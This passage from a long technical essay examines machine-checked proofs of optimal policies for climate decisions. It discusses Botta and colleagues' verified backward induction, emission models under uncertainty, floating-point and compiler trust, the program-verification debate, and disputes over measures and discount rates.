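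In the emissions example, each decade has twelve combinations of a state and an option, because there are two options in each of the four states where a choice remains and one in each of the others. Over seven decades, the program evaluates 84 combinations instead of 268 million sequences. If the number of states and options stays the same, doubling the number of decades only doubles the work.

Writing the proof for a machine also exposed a gap in the simple definition of a policy. Botta and colleagues describe a decision maker who moves among five columns, *a* to *e*, by at most one column at a time. Only column *e* exists at the third step, and the only way to get there from *b* is to move right every time. The simple definition allows a policy that recommends moving left from *b*, which strands the decision maker two steps later. Botta and colleagues therefore require a policy to return,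 with each option, a proof that every state that might follow allows enough further steps. They also restrict policies to states that the decision maker can reach, to avoid unnecessary computation for the others. The 2023 paper has simpler requirements: every state must have at least one option, and every choice at least one possible result.

Botta and colleagues proved all this once, for a whole class of problems, so that scientists would not have to prove it for each program. Textbooks usually explain backward induction through a few examples, each with its own program, and scientists adapt one of them or write their own. Most of these scientists, according to the paper, could never show that their program delivers optimal solutions. With the general program, they fill in the particulars of their problem and get a program and a proof for that problem. The type checker reports anything they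 fill in that breaks a condition of the proof. An expert who writes a faster program for a special case can at least compare its answers with those of the proved one.

The paper also prefers keeping the specification, the program and the proof in one language to the older practice of extracting a program from a proof in a system such as Coq. The type checker then rechecks the program after any change, and a program that no longer meets its specification does not run. A proof on paper does not offer this protection, because later changes to the program are not automatically checked against it.

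### Certain, possible and probable outcomes

The proof does not require known probabilities. If they are unknown in the two-step problem, the transition function only lists the states that may follow each option, and the program needs a measure that does not use probabilities, such as the worst case. By that measure, delaying is the better option at both steps, because its worst outcome is a reward of 2, whereas acting may bring no reward. The section "When the goal itself is disputed" covers how to choose between the average and the worst case.

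The theory treats lists and probabilities alike by requiring only three basic operations on uncertain outcomes. One applies a calculation to every possible outcome, as when the program turns the states that may follow a choice into the rewards they would bring. Another expresses certainty, as a list with one item or a probability of 1.

The remaining operation is needed when there are two or more steps. Each state that may follow the first decision has its own list of states that may follow the second, which gives a list of lists. The operation merges these into one list. When the states have probabilities, it multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the products for paths that end in the same state. In the example, acting and then delaying leaves the world uncommitted with probability 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.675, and committed with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 0.325.

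Mathematicians call a structure with these operations a monad if it obeys a few simple laws. One law is that being certain about an uncertain outcome is the same as the uncertain outcome itself. Cezar Ionescu, a co-author of all four papers, introduced this treatment of uncertain systems in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It also covers fuzzy descriptions, such as "a big increase in global temperature", which can be true to a greater or lesser degree. If every choice has a single certain result, the structure adds nothing and the problem is ordinary planning.

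The proof of Bellman's principle requires the operations, a way to tell which outcomes are possible, and a monotonic measure, so it holds for every kind of uncertainty that has all three. A modeller who replaces probabilities with a list of possible outcomes has to change the transition function and the measure, but not the proof of backward induction.

### Optimal emission policies under three kinds of doubt

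The 2018 paper applied the method to greenhouse gas emissions. A single decision maker, representing the whole world, chooses at each step between low and high emissions. The state consists of the total emissions so far, the current emission level, whether efficient technology for cutting emissions is available, and whether the world is in a "good" or a "bad" condition. At the start, the world is in a good condition, the current emission level is high, total emissions are zero, and efficient technology is not available.

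High emissions add one unit to the running total, and low emissions add nothing. Once the total passes a critical threshold, a good world is more likely to turn bad, and a bad world never recovers. Efficient technology becomes more likely to appear after a certain number of steps, and once it appears, it stays. Decisions may also fail. To account for the inertia of laws and institutions, the authors assumed that low emissions are easier to achieve if emissions are already low, and that high emissions are easier to continue than to resume.

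Doubt about whether decisions will take effect turned out to influence the best policies more than doubt about the technology or about the consequences of passing the threshold. It also favours caution, since postponing cuts until efficient technology arrives is no longer optimal once this doubt is included in the calculation. But doubt about the consequences of passing the threshold makes early cuts less rewarding.

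At least in this model, whether uncertainty about the future is a reason to act or to wait depends on what is uncertain. Botta and colleagues also mention a set-up in which raising and lowering emissions are both optimal, so a proof of optimality may not settle what to do. Decision makers may then prefer the policy with the lower risk.

### How much one decision matters

The 2023 study used the eight states described at the beginning. Besides the probabilities already given, it assumed that a decision to delay also fails one time in ten, so that a transition begins anyway. A committed world stays committed, and a weak economy stays weak with probability 0.9 if a transition starts and 0.7 otherwise.

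The modeller can state a goal, such as "avoid commitment and avoid a weak economy", and the program derives the reward function from it. Botta and colleagues supply a small vocabulary for these goals, with verbs such as "avoid", "enter" and "stay in". A reader who knows no Idris can at least see what the calculation is meant to achieve.

By the study's figures, delaying the transition is better over one decade and still slightly better over two (0.635 to 0.613), but starting it is better over three (0.941 to 0.855). The reward is the number of good decades, meaning those with a strong economy and an uncommitted world. A transition reduces that number at first because it tends to weaken the economy, but increases it later because it makes commitment much less likely.

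The paper measures how much a decision matters by taking the difference in value between the best and worst options and dividing it by the value of the best. Later decisions are optimal in both cases, so the comparison isolates a single mistake. Game theorists have used a similar idea, the "trembling hand", since Reinhard Selten's work of 1975. An adviser who expects the next generation to be short-sighted can replace the optimal later policies with short-sighted ones, and the measure will change to reflect this.

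Over seven decades, starting now brings an average of 2.02 good decades and delaying brings about 1.67, so the measure is 0.35 ÷ 2.02, or 0.173. It is zero in states with only one option, which in this example are all the states where the transition has already begun.

The decision can matter more when a decision to start is less likely to take effect. With the chance that a decision to delay takes effect held at 90%, the measure rises from 0.155 when a decision to start is certain to take effect to 0.173 when the chance is 90%, and peaks at 0.199 at 60%. It then falls to 0.100 at 20% and to zero at 10%, where both decisions lead to a transition one time in ten and it makes no difference which is taken. If a decision to start never takes effect, it is better to delay, because the delay may fail and a transition begin by accident.

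The peak comes from how the parts of the calculation change with the success rate. Deciding to start instead of delaying raises the chance of a transition this decade by the success rate minus 0.1. The advantage of starting is this increase multiplied by what the world loses if no transition begins this decade. When the success rate drops from 90% to 60%, the increase shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, but the loss grows from about 0.44 to about 0.71 good decades because later attempts are more likely to fail as well. The advantage therefore hardly changes. The paper divides it by the value of the best option, which falls from 2.02 to about 1.78, so the result rises.

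Botta and colleagues conclude that doing the right thing is rational over a wide range of uncertainties, even when success becomes unlikely. Their model supports this, but largely because it has no penalty for a failed attempt. A decision to start that does not take effect leaves the world in the same state as a decision to delay would have. Trying is therefore the better choice at any success rate above 10%, as long as a transition is worth having. If a failed attempt used up money or public patience, trying would only become worthwhile at a higher success rate.

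Another result may seem to encourage delay. If the world is still in the initial state a decade from now, the decision will matter far more than it does today (0.567 against 0.173, again with decisions that take effect nine times in ten). The authors reply that the next generation may well not face the decision in that state, and is especially unlikely to if the present generation delays. The second claim seems to be a slip, because by their own probabilities the chance of returning to the initial state is 0.441 after a decision to delay and only 0.049 after a decision to start. The claim is written in ordinary English, so the type checker did not check it.

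The calculation was repeated with higher risks of commitment, partly because a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggested that the original risks were too low. At 90% effectiveness, the measure fell slightly for the present decision, to 0.159, and rose to 0.733 for the same decision a decade later. Starting remained the best choice at every success rate above 10%.

### Other verified solvers, and the size of problem they handle

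Botta and colleagues believe theirs is still the only verified theory of optimal policies for all these kinds of uncertainty, though there are others for probabilities alone. A problem is called a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the choice, as they do in the emissions example.

In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) proved several standard methods correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that helps people write proofs and checks every step but, unlike Idris, does not treat proofs as programs. The researchers derived working solvers from their proofs and found them practical on standard test problems. The solvers need a table that lists every state, which becomes impossible for a system described by, say, thirty yes-or-no conditions, because it has about a billion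 states. For some problems of that kind, the same researchers later verified a method that works on the conditions directly and returns an approximate solution.

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2021) proves in Coq that two standard methods, value iteration and policy iteration, converge to the right answer when decisions go on forever and later rewards count for less. The theorem applies to any finite number of states, but it is a result about the methods and does not provide a solver for large problems.

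Another approach is to leave the solver unverified and check its answers. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They extended Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which is a program that computes the probability of an event or the expected reward in a model with chance and choices. The extended version produces a certificate with each answer, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can use to confirm the answer. They proved the simpler program correct in Isabelle/HOL and used it on a public collection of test models, some with millions of states.

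A certificate saves effort when decisions go on indefinitely. The solver may then have to sweep through all the states thousands of times before its estimates settle, and it can stop too early. The checker needs only one more sweep to confirm an upper limit on the values, provided that sweep raises none of the proposed numbers. Lower limits can require additional information. A certificate saves much less effort in a seven-decade problem, because backward induction visits each state only once per decade.

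By these standards, the models in the emissions studies are tiny. The 2023 model has eight states. In the 2018 model, the number of states grows with the running total of emissions but is still at most eighty after nine decisions. A conventional model of climate and economy would have far too many states for any method that lists them one by one. If it tracked six quantities, such as temperature and national income, at a hundred levels each, it would have a trillion.

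Botta and colleagues would still keep the decision problem small, with few, coarse states that people can understand and dispute, and use detailed models to estimate the probabilities. For example, researchers could run a climate model from many different starting conditions that all count as "uncommitted" and use the share of runs that end in commitment as one probability in the transition function. The proof of optimality then applies to the small problem, with that probability as one of its assumptions.

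## What a proof of correctness leaves open

A proof can settle questions that no amount of testing can. In *Testing versus proving in climate impact research*, Ionescu and Jansson use the example of vulnerability assessments, which estimate how much harm climate change could do to a region. Analysts project several possible futures, work out the harm in each and combine the results into a single figure. Whatever method they use to combine them, the figure should not fall if the harm increases in every future. This is the monotonicity condition that Bellman's principle needs, applied to harm instead of reward. Some assessments violate it because they use the most likely harm as that figure.

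To test the condition, a computer has to generate ways of making harm worse and check the figure after each one. There are infinitely many ways, and a randomly generated function will seldom make every possible harm worse, so a standard testing tool stops without a result. Ionescu and Jansson therefore wrote a generator that adds a random amount to the financial damage and the number of deaths in each future. It covers only one simple kind of worsening, and it can raise false alarms, because adding to a number of deaths close to the largest whole number the computer can store produces a large negative number. A program that adds up the harms needs protection against this in places where an otherwise identical program that takes the largest harm does not.

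A few lines of Agda prove that a measure satisfies the condition if it combines the harms one at a time and each combining operation is monotonic. The proof starts with a single future and shows that adding another never breaks the condition. It covers every list of futures, every way of making them worse, and both measures. Agda's automatic search found most of the steps. The two researchers found proving easier than testing for these measures, though they are very short programs. The researchers noted that languages of this kind had no libraries for routine scientific work such as solving systems of equations.

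### Two errors in policy analysis

Errors in the calculations behind policy advice can sometimes be found without a proof. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff (2010), in *Growth in a Time of Debt*, reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since 1946. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, later obtained the spreadsheet and saw that the formula for the average stopped too early, leaving out five of the twenty countries. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, put the correct figure at growth of 2.2% a year.

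Trying to prove that the formula averaged every country on the list would have exposed the spreadsheet error, but so would checking the cell. The error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the difference came from missing years and from the decision to give each country equal weight, so that one very bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting, which a verified program would have applied just as they intended.

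The other case concerns FUND, a model of the climate and the economy that the American government has used to estimate the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz (2012) warned in *Climate Damages in the FUND Model* that its equation for agriculture could divide by zero. The divisor was 10.24 − 6.4*T*, where *T* is the amount of warming at which a region's farming does best. This is zero when *T* is 1.6 degrees, and the model drew *T* at random from a range that included 1.6. David Anthoff and Richard Tol, who develop the model, replied in the same journal and denied that the equation had distorted their published estimates.

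A random draw will almost never equal 1.6 exactly, so the program can run without crashing. But the divisor is 0.64 when *T* is 1.5 and 0.064 when *T* is 1.59, which makes the estimated effect about ten times as large. A few draws close to 1.6 can dominate the average of thousands of runs while hardly changing the median. Ackerman and Munitz found this problem by reading the equations. A language that forbids division by zero would not have prevented it, because it would still allow division by 0.000001. The modellers would have had to specify how far from zero the divisor must stay, which they would have thought to do only if they had already noticed the problem.

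Ordinary review was therefore enough in both cases, once someone outside the original team looked. A proof has the advantage that a computer repeats the check every time the program changes, whereas Herndon and his colleagues published their correction three years after the original paper.

### A specification that needed its own justification

It is easy to write a specification that is too weak. When Ionescu and Jansson used Agda's search tool to find a function that applies a calculation to every item in a list, the tool produced one that has the right type but returns an empty list for every input.

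Jansson and colleagues require a program that finds the cheapest options to meet three conditions: the minimum cost it reports is no higher than the cost of any option, every option it returns has that minimum cost, and it returns every option that does. A program that always reported a minimum of minus one trillion and returned no options would normally meet all three. They exclude such programs by also requiring the reported minimum to be the cost of one of the options.

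The theory of optimal policies had a subtler problem. Its proof shows that backward induction maximises the value V, which the program calculates one step at a time, applying the measure at each step. A decision maker presumably cares about the total reward over the whole period. Valuing a sequence of policies directly means listing every possible future, adding up the rewards along each, and applying the measure once to the totals. Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, showed that the two methods do not always agree, although both gave 14.4 for acting and then delaying in the two-step problem.

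In one example, the world is either good or bad, and nobody knows the probabilities. The decision maker chooses high emissions, then low, then high. Five futures are possible, with total rewards of 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1. One method applies a measure to the list of totals, and the other calculates the value step by step. If the measure is the worst case, both methods give 1. If it is the sum, the list gives 21 but the step-by-step calculation gives 13. The sum is monotonic, so the original theory allowed it as a measure.

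Brede and Botta proved that the two methods agree if the measure meets three further conditions:

- The measure of a certain outcome is that outcome. A rule that takes the highest value and adds 1 fails.
- Measuring in stages gives the same result as merging all the outcomes and measuring once. The plain average fails. The average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, but if the 2 and the 3 are averaged first, the result is the average of 1 and 2.5, or 1.75.
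- Adding the same reward to every outcome raises the measure by that reward. The sum fails, because adding 5 to each of three outcomes raises it by 15.

Each of these rules breaks only the condition beside it, so no condition follows from the other two.

The failure of the plain average is the most worrying, because an adviser without probabilities might well use it, treating every outcome on the list as equally likely. Suppose the choice is between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that leads either to a state worth 10, with one possible future, or to a state worth nothing, with three possible futures. Backward induction averages 10 and 0, which values the gamble at 5 and makes it the better choice. Averaging the full list of totals (10, 0, 0 and 0) gives 2.5, which makes the certain reward better. The results differ because the first calculation treats the two states as equally likely,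 while the second treats the four futures as equally likely. Explicit probabilities would remove the ambiguity.

A compromise between the average and the worst case also fails, because its value depends on whether the gamble is evaluated all at once or in stages. Suppose a cautious government gives the average and the worst case equal weight. A coin toss brings either a certain reward of 1 or a second toss for 1 or nothing. Evaluated all at once, the gamble has an average of 0.75 and a worst case of 0, so it is worth 0.375. Evaluated in stages, the second toss is worth 0.25, which gives the whole gamble an average of 0.625 and a worst case of 0.25, so it is worth about 0.44. The government might reasonably want this measure, but the proof does not cover it.

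The probability-weighted average and the worst case both meet all three conditions. The 2023 emissions study uses the weighted average, so its results are unaffected. Brede and Botta showed that the conditions are sufficient but left open whether they are necessary.

The type checker correctly accepted the earlier proof, which did prove the theorem as stated. When Brede and Botta presented the theory at the Université catholique de Louvain in 2019, a listener, Marina Martínez Montero, asked whether V was the right thing to maximise. An anonymous reviewer then suggested a simpler proof and weaker conditions. The corrected theorem also has a machine-checked proof, but people had to notice that the theory needed this theorem.

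### Computer arithmetic

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits, and round the result of each operation. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in that order gives exactly 1, but adding them in reverse order gives 0.9999999999999999. In the 2017 theory, Botta and colleagues require a proof that the probabilities of the possible states add up to exactly 1.0, so whether these three probabilities meet the requirement depends on the order in which they are added.

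Agda and Idris can calculate with the computer's built-in numbers but contain no general laws about them. A programmer who needs such a law has to postulate it, and the type checker accepts it without proof. Ionescu and Jansson call a proof that relies on such postulates a conditional proof of correctness, and they admit that floating-point numbers do not have the structure it assumes. They still consider it useful, because scientists often want to know whether a program would be correct if computers used real numbers. A conditional proof can establish this where testing cannot, and every assumption is marked in the text.

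Some of the assumed laws are false. In the proof of the rule for powers, Botta and colleagues postulate that (*x* × *y*) × *z* equals *x* × (*y* × *z*). If *x* and *y* are both 10²⁰⁰ and *z* is 10⁻²⁰⁰, *x* × *y* is too large to store, so the computer records it as infinity. The left side is then infinite, while the right side is about 10²⁰⁰. This is serious in principle, because someone could use such a contradiction to "prove" anything, including that 3 = 5. But the rule for powers is only there to illustrate the notation.

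The proof of Bellman's principle relies on weaker laws. Every number must be less than or equal to itself, and adding the same amount to two numbers must not change their order. Rounding can make two different numbers equal but never reverses their order, so both laws hold for ordinary floating-point numbers. They fail only in special cases involving infinity or "not a number", the result a computer gives for 0 ÷ 0. The weighted average also stays monotonic, as long as the program always adds its terms in the same order.

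The conditions that Brede and Botta added are more fragile because they require exact equality. They still hold for the worst case, since picking the lowest value involves no rounding. The second and third conditions hold only approximately for the weighted average. Brede and Botta mention the problem in a footnote and set it aside.

None of this changes the advice in the emissions example. Each operation introduces an error of about one part in 10¹⁶, and seven decades with eight states require few operations. The accumulated error is far below a trillionth, while starting the transition beats delaying it by 0.35 good decades. Rounding could decide the ranking only if two options were tied. For example, an option that yields 3 with probability 0.1 has exactly the same expected value as a certain 0.3, but a computer calculates its value as 0.30000000000000004 and ranks it first, so a decision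 maker would see one option preferred when the two are equal.

For a problem this small, the adviser could also avoid rounding by calculating with exact fractions. Ionescu and Jansson point out that the necessary laws can then be proved, but that the program is slower. Fractions are not enough for measures that involve roots, such as the geometric mean.

Large models need floating-point numbers, and researchers have developed tools to limit the errors these can cause. *VCFloat2* (Appel and Kellison, 2024) describes a Coq tool that calculates a reliable upper limit on the rounding error of an expression. If the limit for each of the two best options is less than half the gap between their values, rounding cannot have changed their order. Gilot, Bergström and Darulova (2026), in *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless*, added floating-point numbers to a verifier for Scala programs.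 Like an earlier tool, theirs relies on axioms about mathematical functions, but they also verified the axioms against the code that computes those functions.

### The checker, the compiler and the machine

The figures that reach a government also depend on software and hardware that the proof relies on but does not cover. A type checker accepted the proof, a compiler translated the program into machine instructions, and a processor carried them out. Engineers call such parts the trusted base. A fault in any of them can undo the guarantee without changing the proof.

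Proof checkers have faults. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) reports that people had found on average one critical bug a year in Coq. In response, the researchers wrote a new checker for most of Coq's language and proved it correct in Coq itself. They had to assume one central property of the language, because a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

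The best evidence on compilers comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which describes compiling randomly generated programs with several compilers and comparing the results. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had largely proved correct in Coq. The tests found a few errors in CompCert, in an unverified part and in the description of a processor, which omitted a limit on the size of certain numbers. In the verified parts, they found no wrong code after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, because the same tests exposed wrong code in every other compiler.

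*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three systems that coordinate several computers, each with a machine-checked proof. It reports 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The study shows that a reviewer should look in these three places, but it covers only three research prototypes, so it does not show how often verified systems fail.

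A proof may also describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. In *Formally verifying a floating-point division routine with Gappa*, Tatham (2025) analysed a division routine that an engineer had written directly in the instructions of Arm processors. He used the specialised tool Gappa and Rocq (the new name for Coq) to find the routine's largest possible numerical error. He then devised a way to test whether the description he had given Gappa matched the machine code, so the assurance that the proof was about the right program came partly from tests.

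Processors can also make errors. In 1994 Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table on the chip lacked five entries. Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) that a few processor cores per several thousand machines occasionally miscalculate without any warning.

For policy advice, these faults are among the easiest to guard against. Anyone can repeat the calculation on another machine, with another compiler or in another programming language, without having to test the policy itself. The emissions example has only 84 combinations of decade, state and option, so a patient person could do the calculation by hand.

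### When one probability changes

In the two-step problem, the assumed probability that the world stays uncommitted after a delay is 0.75. Suppose the true probability is 0.80. With one decision left, delaying is worth 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2, or 8.4. For the first decision, acting is worth 0.90 × (8 + 8.4), or 14.76, and delaying is worth 0.80 × (10 + 8.4) + 0.20 × 2, or 15.12, so the best first choice changes from Act to Delay.

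The proof and the program are as valid as before. An adviser who used 0.75 would still have kept the contract. But the government would have followed advice that was wrong for the world it lived in, and experience would hardly ever reveal the mistake. To distinguish 0.75 from 0.80 at the error rates used earlier, somebody would have to observe about 440 delays from the same starting state.

The loss depends on the size of the error. If the true probability is 0.80, the government that acts first loses 0.36, or about 2% of what it could have had. The loss is small because 0.80 is close to the probability at which the two options are equally good and the recommendation changes, about 0.777 in this example. If delay were as safe as action, with a probability of 0.90, acting first would bring 15.48 instead of 17.48, a loss of more than 11%.

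An adviser can rely less on a single number by proving a statement about a range. "Act, then Delay" is the best sequence for every probability from 0.65 to about 0.776, if everything else stays the same. Below 0.65 it is better to act both times, and above about 0.777 to delay both times. This is more useful to a government than a recommendation based on 0.75 alone, because experts who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on the range. If their estimates fall on both sides of 0.777, the adviser can at least show them that their disagreement changes the recommendation.

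Changing the 0.75 does not help with possibilities that the model leaves out. In the two-step problem, a committed world never recovers. To find out what happens if it can, the modeller would have to add another transition and solve the problem again. Whether the states and probabilities are good enough is a matter for validation.

### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists and philosophers debated these limits long before anyone verified climate policies. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors, rather than because of the proof alone. De Millo and his co-authors argued that nobody would do this for proofs about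 programs, which are long and dull. They also expected the specification of a real program to be about as long and intricate as the program itself.

De Millo and his co-authors were right that few people would read such proofs. When researchers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009, the proof ran to about 200,000 lines for a program of fewer than 10,000. But a computer had checked the proof, which answers much of their objection. A checker applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof, and thousands of people use the same checker for unrelated proofs, so it gets the scrutiny that each separate proof lacks. They had also doubted that anyone could verify programs of practical size, and seL4 and the CompCert compiler are counterexamples.

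The objection is harder to dismiss for specifications, because a checker cannot establish whether V is the quantity a decision maker cares about. Brede and Botta's correction began with a question at a talk and improved in peer review, which is the kind of process that De Millo and his co-authors described. The process worked partly because the theory is short enough to print in a journal article, and people would raise fewer questions about a specification thousands of pages long.

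In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object like a theorem, from a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. A proof can establish properties of the algorithm, but it cannot establish with certainty that a particular machine behaves as its description says, because that is an empirical question.

Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented their field. They said that researchers in verification knew that a proof concerns a mathematical description of a machine. Other researchers had been extending their proofs from the program to the compiler, and then to the design of the processor. This leaves fewer things to trust, though the physical device may still be faulty. The two sides disagreed more about whether to call the result "verified" than about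 the facts. If a guarantee is a statement established on listed assumptions, Fetzer's argument is a reason to include the assumption that the machine works correctly.

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) had made a more damaging argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, that a program works with a model of the world and the model always leaves things out. A proof can relate the program to its specification, but both rely on the model, and there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. When people act on the program's output, the things the model left out can still affect what happens. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not thought of the moon.

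Cantwell Smith's objection could be raised against any use of mathematics, and engineers still build bridges. But engineers find out what their models have left out by loading real wings until they break and driving real routes. Advice on an untestable decision seldom gets this kind of correction, so the objection is strongest in the cases for which Botta and colleagues recommend proofs.

Premise 4, that formal methods can supply a guarantee for advice on climate policy, is therefore true in the sense of the contract described at the beginning, under assumptions that include the transition function, the measure and the machine. A government that wants to know whether the policies will be good for the actual climate also needs evidence for the transition function, which no proof of optimality provides.

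## When the goal itself is disputed

A proof of optimality takes the rewards and the measure as given. If the people concerned have not agreed on these, an adviser can prove two contradictory recommendations optimal, each under a different choice of rewards or measure.

The emissions example shows how easily this can happen. Its goal is a decade that ends with both a strong economy and an uncommitted world. A government might care about only one of the two. The probability of reaching each goal after one decade is:

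| Goal | Start | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted world | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Strong economy | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.292 | 0.468 |

The transition function is the same in every row, so better climate data could change the figures but could not determine which row a government should use.

Botta and colleagues see disagreement about the goal as a second difference between climate policy and engineering, besides the lack of outcome tests. They contrast climate decisions with those of a passer-by who finds a child in a burning car. Everyone agrees that the passer-by should try to get the child out, so it is clear which actions deserve praise or blame. Engineering goals, they write, are also typically well understood, but in climate policy there is little agreement on how to value the risks, especially those centuries ahead, because the answer depends on assumptions about what future generations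 will want.

### A dam that became a barrier

Engineers sometimes work towards disputed goals. After a North Sea flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch government planned to close the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a solid dam. The dam would have turned the tidal estuary into a still lake and destroyed its oyster and mussel beds. Fishermen and conservationists protested, while many local people wanted the dam finished as soon as possible. In the mid-1970s, with part of the dam already built, the government and parliament chose a more expensive storm barrier instead. The barrier, which opened in 1986, has 62 steel gates that stay open in normal weather and close in a storm.

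Calculating loads could not have settled whether to protect the oysters. But once parliament had decided, the engineers could work to a requirement that the barrier withstand a storm surge with a 1 in 4,000 chance of occurring in any year.

Even without a public dispute, engineers often have conflicting goals. Jansson and colleagues say this is true of most engineering applications. One of their examples is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. When the hot gas inside becomes unstable, operators may have to inject neon and deuterium to protect the reactor, and they have to limit both the heat released and a dangerous current of very fast electrons.

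Engineering therefore differs more in how people can end a disagreement than in whether they have one. The Dutch parliament could decide on behalf of most of the people affected, and those people's children can see how the estuary has changed and press for a different use of the gates. No parliament represents everyone affected by a decision on emissions, and most of those people have not been born.

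### Average or worst case

Some value judgements, such as the choice of measure, are hard to notice because they look like technical settings. In the two-step problem, acting first is better on average, but delaying is better in the worst case, by 2 to 0.

The worst-case rule favours delay here because it does not use probabilities, although many people would expect a cautious rule to favour action on the climate. Acting reduces the chance of a committed world from 0.25 to 0.10, but delay would still have the better worst case if acting reduced that chance to one in a million.

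In the emissions example, the world may become committed in the first decade whatever the government decides. Every sequence of policies therefore has a worst-case value of zero, however many decades the government considers, and an adviser could truthfully describe any of them as provably optimal, including one that always delays.

The average suits the haulage firm, which sends out its vans on thousands of mornings and can expect the good and bad ones to balance out. A government that makes a decision only once can't rely on that. Jansson and colleagues point out that using the average implies neither seeking nor avoiding risk, and that it is the wrong choice for decision makers who want to minimise the risk of unlikely disasters. Many economists would keep the average and account for caution in the rewards instead, for example by treating the loss of half of someone's income as more than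 twice as bad as the loss of a quarter, though somebody still has to decide how much worse it is.

In their 2017 theory, Botta and colleagues insist that nobody can free decision makers from responsibility for this choice.

Jansson and colleagues illustrate the effect with a curve of possible climate damage against spending on climate policy. The damage is fairly certain if spending is very low or very high, but uncertain in between, so the levels of spending a decision maker could defend depend on whether they judge the damage by its best or worst case. The paper's conclusion that people with the same data but different attitudes to risk can rationally favour contradictory policies is sound. The paper also suggests that this is often the real source of disagreement in society, but that claim needs evidence about actual disputes, and the curve contains no measurements or model results.

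### The weight of the distant future

Economists usually give future gains and losses less weight than present ones. At a discount rate *r* per year, a loss of *L* that occurs in *t* years has a present value of *L* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ. A loss of 1,000 dollars in 200 years is worth about 137 dollars today at 1%, but about 39 cents at 4%. An adviser who uses 1% could therefore recommend spending 100 dollars today to prevent the loss, while one who uses 4% would call that spending a waste.

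The best-known dispute about this rate followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, *The Economics of Climate Change*, which called for strong and early cuts in emissions. Stern and his critics mostly used the same formula:

discount rate = pure time preference + *η* × growth in consumption

Pure time preference is the discount applied to people's welfare merely because they live later. The other term allows for future people being richer, which would make an extra dollar worth less to them. *η* (eta) specifies how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. Stern set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out. With *η* at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%.

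William Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that the discount rate should match the returns people earn on investments. Otherwise, governments would spend money on the climate when investing it elsewhere could make later generations better off. He used a pure time preference of 1.5% and an *η* of 2, which give a rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%. When he put Stern's values into his own model, the recommended carbon price rose about tenfold.

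Expert opinion has since settled closer to Stern's rate. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed about 200 experts on discounting. The median recommended rate was 2%, which more than three-quarters of the experts found acceptable. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put similar questions to philosophers and gave the result in their title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The US Environmental Protection Agency used 2% as its central rate in 2023. At that rate, it estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does 190 dollars of damage, compared with 120 dollars at 2.5% and 340 dollars at 1.5%.

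Even a one-point difference in the discount rate matters a great deal over two centuries. A loss of 1,000 dollars in 200 years has a present value of 19 dollars at 2% and less than 3 dollars at 3%. A survey of specialists also cannot establish how much weight other people should give their descendants.

Discounting can change the recommendation as well as the figures. If each step of the two-step problem lasts ten years, the better first move switches from acting to delaying when the discount rate rises above about 4.1% a year. In the emissions example with seven decades, the switch from starting to delaying comes at about 4.9%. The proof of backward induction holds at all these rates.

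According to the 2023 paper, a decision maker would have to be very short-sighted, or discount future benefits very heavily, to prefer delay. Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate would be high enough to favor delay if a good decade counts as a quantity of goods, like income. If it counts as welfare, the comparable rate is his pure time preference of 1.5%, and starting is clearly better. The model does not specify which it is.

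### Prices for unlike goods

A model that turns all consequences into one figure also needs exchange rates between them. Jansson and colleagues start with a simple case, asking how many dollars it is worth to arrive an hour earlier on a six-hour drive, and then ask how many human lives people should give up to prevent the Greenland ice sheet from melting. Economists call these exchange rates prices. Nearly all climate-economy models used for policy advice use a system of prices, which makes the problem much easier to solve but hides how difficult the prices are to set.

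Leaving one side out is no solution, because, as the paper points out, a government could easily meet its emission targets through mass starvation.

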